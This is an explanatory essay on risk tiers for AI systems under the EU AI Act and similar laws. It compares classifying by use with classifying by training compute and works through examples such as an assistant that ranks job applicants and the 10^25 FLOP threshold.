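# Risk tiers for AI systems and public notification of high-risk models

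## What a risk tier is and what it assumes

A risk tier is a category in a law or company policy that determines which duties apply to an AI product, based on the harm the drafters expect from products in that category. The best-known set is in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that bans a few practices, places strict requirements on a "high-risk" category, requires openness towards users in some other cases, and leaves most software alone. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places spam filters, product suggestions and customer-service chatbots near the bottom of the scale, and credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits in the high-risk category.

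The case for tiers is practical. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that unless regulators intervene against every AI system, somebody has to classify them. People disagree about what to classify and whether the label will still be accurate once the product is in use.

### One chatbot, taken apart

A bank's customer-service chatbot is built around an AI model, which is the trained program itself. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and defined a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure that connects them). An AI system is the model plus other components, including an interface for input and output. For the bank, those components might be a chat window,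 a standing instruction to stay on the subject of banking, a filter for abusive language and a link to current interest rates. The bank's model is probably a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and fit into many different systems. A games studio may be using the same model to write code.

Up to three organisations are involved in the chatbot, and the Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, give each a role. The laboratory that trained the model and put it on the market is the model's provider. The software firm that built the chatbot and sells it under its own name is the system's provider. The bank, which uses the chatbot in its own work, is the deployer. One company can hold all three roles. When different companies hold them, responsibility for harm can depend on the distinction between model and system. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese dispute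 over an application called AlienChat, whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that system-level components had led the model to produce the material.

The last term is deployment context, which covers the task, the users, the people affected, and the tools, permissions and safeguards around the model. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) turns this into questions a reviewer can ask a deployer, such as what information goes in, what task the model performs and who the users are. Suppose the bank now uses the same model to score loan applications. The model's parameters are unchanged, but the people affected can now be refused a mortgage, and the product has moved from light transparency duties into the AI Act's high-risk category.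 The rules for uses like this one start to apply in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable.

### Risk as expected harm

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. The amendments of July 2026 left the wording alone, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The word "combined" leaves a good deal open. The plainest reading is the average harm to expect, which means multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity and adding up the results. With the model and the context written in, that becomes:

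R(m, c) = Σ P(h | m, c) × S(h)

Here m is the model, c is the deployment context, and the sum runs over every possible harm h. P(h | m, c) is the probability of that harm when the model is used in that context, and S(h) is its severity. Each harm needs a full description ("a patient receives ten times the right dose", not "a wrong answer"), since the same wrong answer can be trivial in one context and fatal in another. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from the same kind of formula and conclude that risk is "not an intrinsic scalar property" of a model considered in isolation, which means that a model has no single risk number until someone specifies where it will run.

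Context affects both the probability and the severity of harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. For an agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, the probability rises with each step it takes before a person checks its work. If each step independently carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is about 10% after 100 steps and about 63% after 1,000. The deployer decides how many steps pass before review. Severity also depends on context, because an error does less harm if someone catches it in time to undo it. A bank whose staff check loan refusals before the letters go out runs a lower risk than one that sends them automatically, even if both use the same model and it makes the same mistakes.

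### The stable-risk assumption

A risk tier applies one label to many situations. This relies on the stable-risk assumption, which is that whatever a scheme sorts carries about the same risk across settings and over time. Legislators do not normally state this assumption, and the closest published statement comes from a critic. In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that risk categories take for granted that the behaviour of systems stays "largely invariant across contexts" and that regulators can list the risks in advance. This is somewhat unfair to the AI Act, which clearly allows for some change, since it makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system answerable as its provider. Still, Paz has identified the assumption behind the labels. It consists of three claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

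- Risk carries over between settings: a model that is harmless in one product will be about as harmless in the next.
- Risk persists over time: the tier that fitted on the day of release still fits a year later.
- Somebody can measure the risk before release, early enough for the tier to make a difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use phishing emails to argue against the idea that risk carries over. A phishing email is an ordinary message asking someone to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model drafting the message doesn't have access to, so a model could refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails.

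The way developers now work makes it harder to assume that a model's risk tier will remain accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power while it answers. Deployers also extend what a model can do by connecting it to new tools and widening its permissions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for regular reassessment as abilities and evidence change.

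Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict real-world risk, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a query without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. It also found that estimates pooled over many queries can predict the risk on queries the testers have not tried. Measurement can therefore still be useful, though presumably only if testers sample the kinds of queries users will ask.

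Sorting by use also relies on this assumption. A rule that treats all credit scoring as high-risk fixes the use but lets the model and the rest of the deployment vary, so it works only if one bank's credit scoring is roughly as risky as another's. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) repeats the objection that classifying by intended use leaves no room to adjust when circumstances change, and so can make the rules too strict or too lenient.

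Each tier covers a band of risk, so R can vary within the band without making the label wrong. A tier based on the model alone works if changing the context rarely moves R across a boundary. Wide bands make this condition easier to meet, but they put rather different risks under the same duties.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up, and the unit of loss is arbitrary. Three organisations use the same model for a year, and it errs on 1% of queries, whatever the subject.

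| Setting | Queries | Errors at 1% | Loss per error | Total expected loss | Total if the error rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| Job screening | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Dosing advice | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Halving the error rate would be difficult engineering, and it would halve each total. Moving the unchanged model from film recommendations to job screening multiplies the total by 50, and moving it from there to dosing advice multiplies it by another 20, a thousandfold increase overall. If the tier boundaries are set at 1,000 and 20,000, which are also invented figures, the three settings fall in three different tiers and stay there after the error rate halves. The film service would need a model that errs on 10% of queries to reach the middle tier, and the dosing service would need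 one that errs on fewer than 0.2% to leave the top tier.

The size of the gap depends on whether one counts expected loss per query or per year. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a harm can look improbable per interaction and very probable per year, and that a company can choose whichever figure makes its product look safer. Here, the expected loss per query is 0.0001 for films and 100 for dosing, a millionfold difference. The yearly difference is a thousandfold, because the film service handles a thousand times as many queries.

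The example favours model-based tiers in one respect, because it assumes the same error rate in every setting, while a real model may be more accurate about films than about drug interactions. But the arithmetic also gives a reason for rules at the level of the model, since a more accurate model reduces losses in all three settings at once. Halving its error rate cuts the combined loss from 105,100 to 52,550 without any regulator having to find out who uses it for what. However, an inspector cannot use the error rate to decide which of the three settings to inspect.

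### What the example leaves out

Every loss in the table comes from a mistake, but some of the harms that worry governments most would come from a model doing exactly what a user asked. The *International AI Safety Report* recounts that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A model with that ability has it in every application. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) separates the two kinds of concern. Engineers judge "downstream" safety in the context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the roads and weather it will meet. "Upstream" safety covers matters beyond any one application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

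Suppose, as a fourth invented number, that each of the three settings carries a one-in-ten-million chance per year that someone gets decisive help from the model towards a disaster with a loss of one trillion. That adds 100,000 to every row, bringing the totals to 100,100 for films, 105,000 for job screening and 200,000 for dosing advice. The highest total is now about twice the lowest, rather than a thousand times. All three settings are in the top tier, so a single label on the model would be correct.

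The result depends on a probability that nobody knows. If it is one in a hundred billion, the addition is 10, which is too small to matter. Gasiola and colleagues note that some events are too rare or too far off for anyone to measure their probability, and that a simple average can lead a regulator to classify an extreme but unlikely harm as minimal risk. They describe a "severity-first" alternative, in which a regulator first asks how bad the harm would be and considers its probability only if the harm is severe enough. In their reading, the AI Act already leans this way. With exceptions, it prohibits police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public spaces, regardless of how probable the harm is in a given case.

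It is also a simplification to assume that a model is equally dangerous in every setting. A model in a film service that offers a menu and no text box gives very little help to someone who wants to poison people. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that weapons knowledge is a property of the model in any useful sense. They argue that information on pathogens is already online, that the hard parts are obtaining materials and working in a laboratory, and that most of the questions a person would ask a model would look like ordinary biology. They concede some exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Their essay predates the 2025 releases, and the *International AI Safety Report* says it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

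A reply to them, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Model providers cannot foresee every risk that arises once somebody else adds tools and an operating environment, but preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data works better inside the model than in each product built on it. This view seems right, and it leaves the narrower question of how many serious harms resemble the dosing error and how many resemble the trillion-unit disaster.

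### What a scheme can sort, and what duties can follow

A scheme can sort uses, so that credit scoring is high-risk whichever model does it. It can sort models by the computing power used to train them or by the dangerous abilities that testers find. It can sort developers, so that a company's duties depend on what it is and does as a whole. Or it can sort deployments, judging each combination of model, tools, users and safeguards separately. Schemes can also mix these approaches. According to the European Parliament's summary, the AI Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

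Four kinds of duty recur in risk-tier schemes. Regulator notification sends information to an authority, which may keep it confidential. A public register lists systems or models for anyone to see. Individual notice informs people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. A deployment limit delays or forbids a model's release, or restricts who may use it and for what. A mistaken tier does more harm under some of these duties than others, because an authority can quickly correct a register entry but cannot undo the wrongly permitted release of a downloadable model.

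## The case for sorting AI systems by their use

Most safety law already sorts things by what people use them for. Those who want AI law to do the same argue that a model hurts people only when somebody applies it to a task, and that the task largely determines who can get hurt and how badly. In the invented example above, changing the setting affected the expected loss far more than improving the model did. On this view, a regulator with a small staff learns more by asking where a system will be used than by asking how capable it is.

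When AI systems are sorted by use, the reasons for a high-risk label concern people and institutions rather than particular models. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), hiring software is high-risk because recruitment is the main way into the labour market, a decision at that stage can shape someone's livelihood, and employers have more power and information than applicants. These reasons will hold just as well after the next model is released, which is an advantage over a rule that depends on test scores.

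Sorting by use also has a long record outside AI. For decades, European product law has required makers of lifts, toys and medical devices to show before sale that a product is safe for its purpose, and the AI Act adopts much of that system. A manufacturer can work out its duties from its own sales plans, without waiting for a laboratory to test whether its model has dangerous capabilities.

Sorting AI systems by use also limits the cost of regulation. The Commission's draft treats the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, which spares most AI systems even in sensitive areas such as employment. Software that helps an employer score CVs is high-risk, but software that helps a candidate rewrite a CV for a particular vacancy is not, because the candidate controls it and the employer makes the selection elsewhere. Both could run on the same model, so a rule aimed at the model would have to burden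 both or neither.

### Banned practices

The AI Act's strictest category, the prohibited practices in Article 5, consists almost entirely of uses of AI rather than kinds of AI. The Commission's web page on the Act lists nine of these practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in school.

The same face recognition software could fall into different legal categories depending on its use. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in a passport chip performs verification, which is not high-risk. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, the European Commission treats that check as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. Police who scan faces live in a public place are breaking the law unless an exception applies, and a system that qualifies for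 an exception is still high-risk.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

A system that Article 5 does not ban can become high-risk in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), depends on the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover goods such as toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product against the legal requirements.

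It can be difficult to decide whether software is a "safety component". Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, describes AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. It may still count as a safety component because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. EU legislators have since rewritten the definition because they thought it risked covering too much. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar ends is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The gas software probably still qualifies under that exception. The product route therefore depends on the effects of failure as well as on purpose, and a supplier has to consider those effects even if it never meant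 its software to protect anyone.

The same regulation moves AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The second route, in Article 6(2), covers stand-alone systems whose intended purpose appears in Annex III. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a closed list of uses. The essential services list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not scoring a company from its balance sheet. The Commission's draft excludes company scoring even when the assessment covers an owner who is backing the company's loan.

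An AI system stays in the same risk tier even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems are already required to have human oversight. A bank whose staff check its AI system's loan refusals therefore gets no lower tier, even though the checks reduce the risk.

The Commission can amend Annex III without a new law. Article 7 lets it add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and carries at least as much risk as those already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission must review the list every year, but it cannot use Article 7 to create a ninth area.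 If companion chatbots turned out to seriously harm teenagers, for instance, the Commission would have to fit them into an existing area or ask for new legislation.

### The exemption for minor tasks

A provider can still exempt a system that falls under a listed use if the system's purpose meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or confirming with an official register that an applicant is a qualified lawyer.
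- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed document.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. An audit of anonymised hiring records for bias would qualify.
- It prepares for an assessment that comes later, for example by giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

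The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people cannot qualify under any of them. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate, for example, someone's reliability, health or performance at work. Adding a function can change a product's classification. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it also compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates.

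Providers make this judgement themselves. They must document their reasoning and register the system. An authority that disagrees can require them to comply, and can fine them if they mislabelled the system to avoid the rules. According to the European Commission, there is no separate assessment of harm beyond the four conditions, so a system that meets one of them can be exempt even if some risk remains. Nor can a provider leave the category by presenting excellent evidence that its ranking tool harms no one. Classification therefore takes little work and is fairly predictable, but it depends heavily on the stable-risk assumption.

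### Why scholars dispute the pyramid

Popular accounts of the Act show it as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Commission's web page has one, and a European Parliament research note has a similar one. Legal scholars dispute the picture, mainly because the levels can overlap but the pyramid shows them as separate.

"Limited risk" is a popular name for the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. These duties apply on top of the high-risk ones whenever a system meets both descriptions. The Commission's draft mentions hiring software that could interview applicants through an avatar. This software is high-risk because it evaluates candidates and has transparency duties because it converses with them, so it would be on two levels of the pyramid at once. General-purpose models have no level because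 the Act deals with them in a separate chapter. Some scholars, including Martin Ebers, object more broadly that categories fixed in advance are a poor substitute for weighing the actual risks.

### An assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer has 300 applications for one job. Someone in personnel uploads them to a commercial general-purpose AI assistant and asks it to rank the five best candidates.

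Article 5 does not prohibit this, and the assistant is not part of a lift or a medical device, so it can be high-risk only if its use is listed in Annex III. That list covers AI for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. In a nearly identical example, the draft guidelines classify a tool that gives recruiters a "top 5 candidates" list as high-risk, even though recruiters remain free to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

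The exemption does not apply, because ranking involves a value judgement and so is not a narrow procedural task, and because evaluating named people's skills and experience is profiling. The vendor also could not qualify by dividing the work among several AI agents, with one extracting text from the CVs, another scoring them and a third drafting the shortlist. The European Commission would treat the combination as a single system if its joint output materially influences the decision.

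The ranking is therefore a high-risk use. It is less clear whether the assistant was already a high-risk system when the vendor sold it, and so who has to meet the provider's duties. This depends on the assistant's intended purpose, which could be nearly anything for a general-purpose assistant. Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

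Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose if the vendor presents the assistant as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The outcome for the employer therefore depends on the vendor's materials.

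| How the vendor presents the assistant | High-risk when sold? | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for any office task, with no exclusions | Yes | The vendor |
| Terms of service exclude hiring, but a sales demonstration ranks CVs | Yes | The vendor |
| All materials clearly exclude hiring and the other listed uses | No | Probably the employer |

The last row depends on Article 25, which transfers duties when somebody changes a product or its use. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The employer seems to have changed the system's intended purpose by typing a request. It is not entirely clear whether such ordinary use counts as changing the intended purpose, and the Commission is preparing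 separate guidelines on Article 25.

If the employer becomes the provider, it takes on duties designed for software manufacturers, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. Normally the original vendor must help. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union specified that this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But a vendor that has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk doesn't have to provide any of this. The employer in the last row would then have a manufacturer's duties but no right under this article to the vendor's information. That would presumably keep a careful employer from using the system this way, which may be what the legislators wanted, though a careless employer will probably never learn that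 it has become a provider.

### Every assistant, or every disclaimer?

Paragraph 12 is open to an objection. Vendors sell assistants as tools for almost everything, and an assistant that can summarise a report can also rank CVs, mark essays or assess a loan application. If a broad presentation and foreseeable uses are enough to make an assistant high-risk, practically every assistant on the market is high-risk, including one that a household uses for recipes, and the promise to leave harmless uses alone is broken. If consistent exclusions are enough to avoid that result, every vendor will write them, and an assistant's tier will depend on how well its vendor drafts them.

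Insofar as its draft addresses the question, the European Commission counts exclusions only when the rest of the vendor's conduct matches them. A vendor cannot rely on a line in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. Providers classify their own systems, but market surveillance authorities supervise them.

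A footnote in the employment chapter is more useful than paragraph 12 on the first half of the objection. In it, the European Commission does not consider software for evaluating tender offers high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate an offer from a self-employed person. Capability alone therefore does not make a system high-risk, and a vendor can keep a general assistant out of the category by excluding the listed uses everywhere.

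The second half of the objection is largely right. A coherent exclusion decides the vendor's tier, even if many customers ignore it. Paragraph 12 covers how the vendor describes and limits the product but does not expressly require the vendor to make the assistant refuse to rank CVs. Article 25 covers some of these cases on the employer's side, but the information gap just described remains.

Paragraph 12 is also in tension with the Act's definitions, which separate a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It treats foreseeability as evidence of purpose, which brings capability into a scheme that is supposed to sort by use. Freshfields writes that a broadly presented system "may potentially" have a high-risk purpose, which is slightly more cautious than the "will" in the Commission's draft.

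The guidelines on high-risk classification are still a draft. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission published it on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it had not appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

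### The delayed timetable

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under the original Act, the rules for listed uses would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament's research note gives 29 May 2026 as the date the regulation was adopted, but the regulation records Parliament's position on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the final act on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

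The legislators explain that national authorities were slow to take shape and the technical standards were not ready. The missing standards are a serious problem for providers, because a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, while a company without one has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate accuracy means. According to the European Parliament, the Commission requested standards from two European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

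Sorting by use is not entirely to blame for the delay, since detailed duties for large models would need standards too. But because of the delay, there are no results yet to show whether the high-risk rules work.

Systems already on sale get further relief. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer's ranking tool that launches in November 2027 and never changes much could stay outside the rules indefinitely, but a tool that is reworked every few months will probably lose this protection soon.

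### A ban that looks beyond purpose

The amending regulation also adds a prohibition that does not fit sorting by use. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has covered AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The legislators were responding to the spread of "nudification" apps.

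A ban based on intended purpose alone would cover an app that advertises undressing people in photographs. It would miss a general image generator whose provider never meant it for this but did little to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union therefore wrote two tests for providers. Placing a system on the market is illegal if its intended purpose is to generate the material. It is also illegal if both of the following are true:

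- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Developing the technical capability remains legal under the second test. But if two companies offered the same model for the same innocent purpose, only the one without working safeguards would break the law. The legislators' examples of possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Whether a company complies can also change over time, because the legislators measure adequacy against the state of the art and expect providers to react when users find ways around the safeguards.

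The test for deployers is also purpose. They break this rule only if they use a system in order to produce the material, so accidental output is not a violation.

The ban is narrow, and most of the case for sorting by use still holds. But legislators who had built nearly the whole scheme around intended purpose decided that this test was not enough when a general product made one specific harm easy. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines responds to a similar problem, but a vendor can resolve that one by writing better documents, while the ban requires safeguards that work.

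### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also sorts AI systems mainly by use. Its "high-impact" category covers AI that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including hiring and loan screening. Companies must check in advance whether their systems belong in this category, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm. In the EU, an unsure provider can ask a help desk or a market surveillance authority questions, but it must still decide for itself. The Korean government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

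Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, defined a high-risk system as one that, "when deployed", makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one, in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. For the employer with 300 applications, this definition gives a more direct answer than the EU's, because it depends on what the assistant does in the hiring process rather than on what the vendor wrote about it. In August 2025, Colorado legislators postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026, and the 2024 text is a better guide to how they first defined the category than to what the law requires of companies today.

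## The case for sorting models by computing power or capability

Rules based on how an AI system is used apply only once someone has chosen a use. This works for hiring software, because an inspector can visit the employer. It does little to stop someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, because that person won't comply with requirements such as a conformity assessment. To prevent this kind of harm, a regulator has to act earlier, most obviously by regulating the model itself.

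### Why start with the model

Some abilities are dangerous wherever a model is available. In the invented example above, even the film service was in the top tier because of a tiny chance that it would give decisive help towards a trillion-unit disaster. If a laboratory rents one such model to 10,000 businesses, a regulator that sorts by use has to inspect 10,000 products and will keep finding the same ability, whereas a regulator that sorts models has only one to inspect.

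The developer is also almost the only party that can test for such abilities before release. A bank that rents a model over the internet gets it after release, sees only what the developer's filters let through, and probably has no specialists such as virologists on staff. Outside specialists can test a model early, but only with the developer's permission or a legal power to demand access. The European Commission has had that power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Early testing matters most for downloadable models because the developer cannot recall them after release.

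Nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and developers can estimate it sooner because they have to reserve chips before they start. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

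Computing on this scale is also hard to hide, because a landlord, a power company and an auditor would all have some record of it. The Commission's worked examples put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assume that training achieves half of that. At this rate, 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would keep about 2,600 chips busy for 90 days.

### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

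The AI Act has an upper tier of general-purpose models for "models with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That is difficult to judge, so the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

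The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's rough test for these is 10^23 FLOP plus the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. Models that can only transcribe speech or forecast the weather are outside the chapter, however much compute they used.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an upper-tier model must also evaluate the model (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it loses the exemptions that open-source models otherwise get. A crude entry test is easier to defend because most of these duties require a company to find out what its model can do, and none depends on the model having proved dangerous.

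The legislators knew that compute was a crude test. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. The main advantage of compute is that a provider can calculate it. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because reaching it costs tens of millions, and only a handful of companies develop models in this tier, according to the European Commission.

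### Working out the number

For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the Commission accepts a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^25 |
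|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6×10^25 FLOP | Above |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model could also cross it by training on about 24 trillion tokens. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in a provider's estimate, so a model trained with between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP could fall on either side of the threshold, but neither model in the table is that close.

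In the Commission's own sample of small models, compute tracks size only loosely. A language model with 600 million parameters is above the lower compute threshold of 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The compute formula can't be used to tell which of the two is more capable.

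A provider has these figures, but outsiders often do not. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, and where a developer publishes too little, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of Meta's Llama 3 models had used 6.3×10^24 FLOP, the same as the smaller model in the table, but the method estimated 2.0×10^25, wrongly placing it above the threshold. A developer can therefore keep its compute from the public fairly easily, though it would struggle to disguise it from an inspector who can see the invoices.

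### Leaving the tier, and being put in it

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission suggests evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the architecture and training data. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change.

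The Commission will not release a model from the tier because its provider has installed safeguards such as filters, or plans to. If it did, the provider would no longer have a duty under this chapter to keep those safeguards working. The rule seems harsh compared with the EU's ban on generating intimate images, under which adequate safeguards can determine whether a product is legal.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's copy, *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy of training) and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can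 use. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

These criteria partly answer an objection from Khutsishvili (2025), who argues in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of models and assumes that it follows from capabilities. Khutsishvili expects such a law to produce technical compliance while regulators overlook the institutions and surroundings that determine whether harm occurs. The objection fits the 10^25 presumption, since two providers with identical models fall in the same tier even if one has a hundred customers and the other a hundred million. It applies less to designation, which can take into account facts about deployment such as the number of users and access to tools. But officials must notice a model and make a case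 before designating it, while the presumption requires only a calculation of training compute.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Companies constantly adapt each other's models, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data. If everyone who adapted a model counted as a provider, thousands of small firms would have the same duties as an AI laboratory. The Commission therefore treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

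For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third of the original training compute is 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. Since fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters, reaching a third of the compute takes a third as much data as the original training, or 5 trillion tokens. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of contracts uses 1/15,000 of the original compute.

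A modifier who does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which the modifier of the same large model would reach after about 1.4 trillion tokens. A laboratory that keeps its compute figures secret can therefore leave its customers worse off.

If a modifier becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, it must notify the Commission and take on the tier's duties, but it only has to document the modification. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as forward-looking. Obligations can also depend on who operates the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

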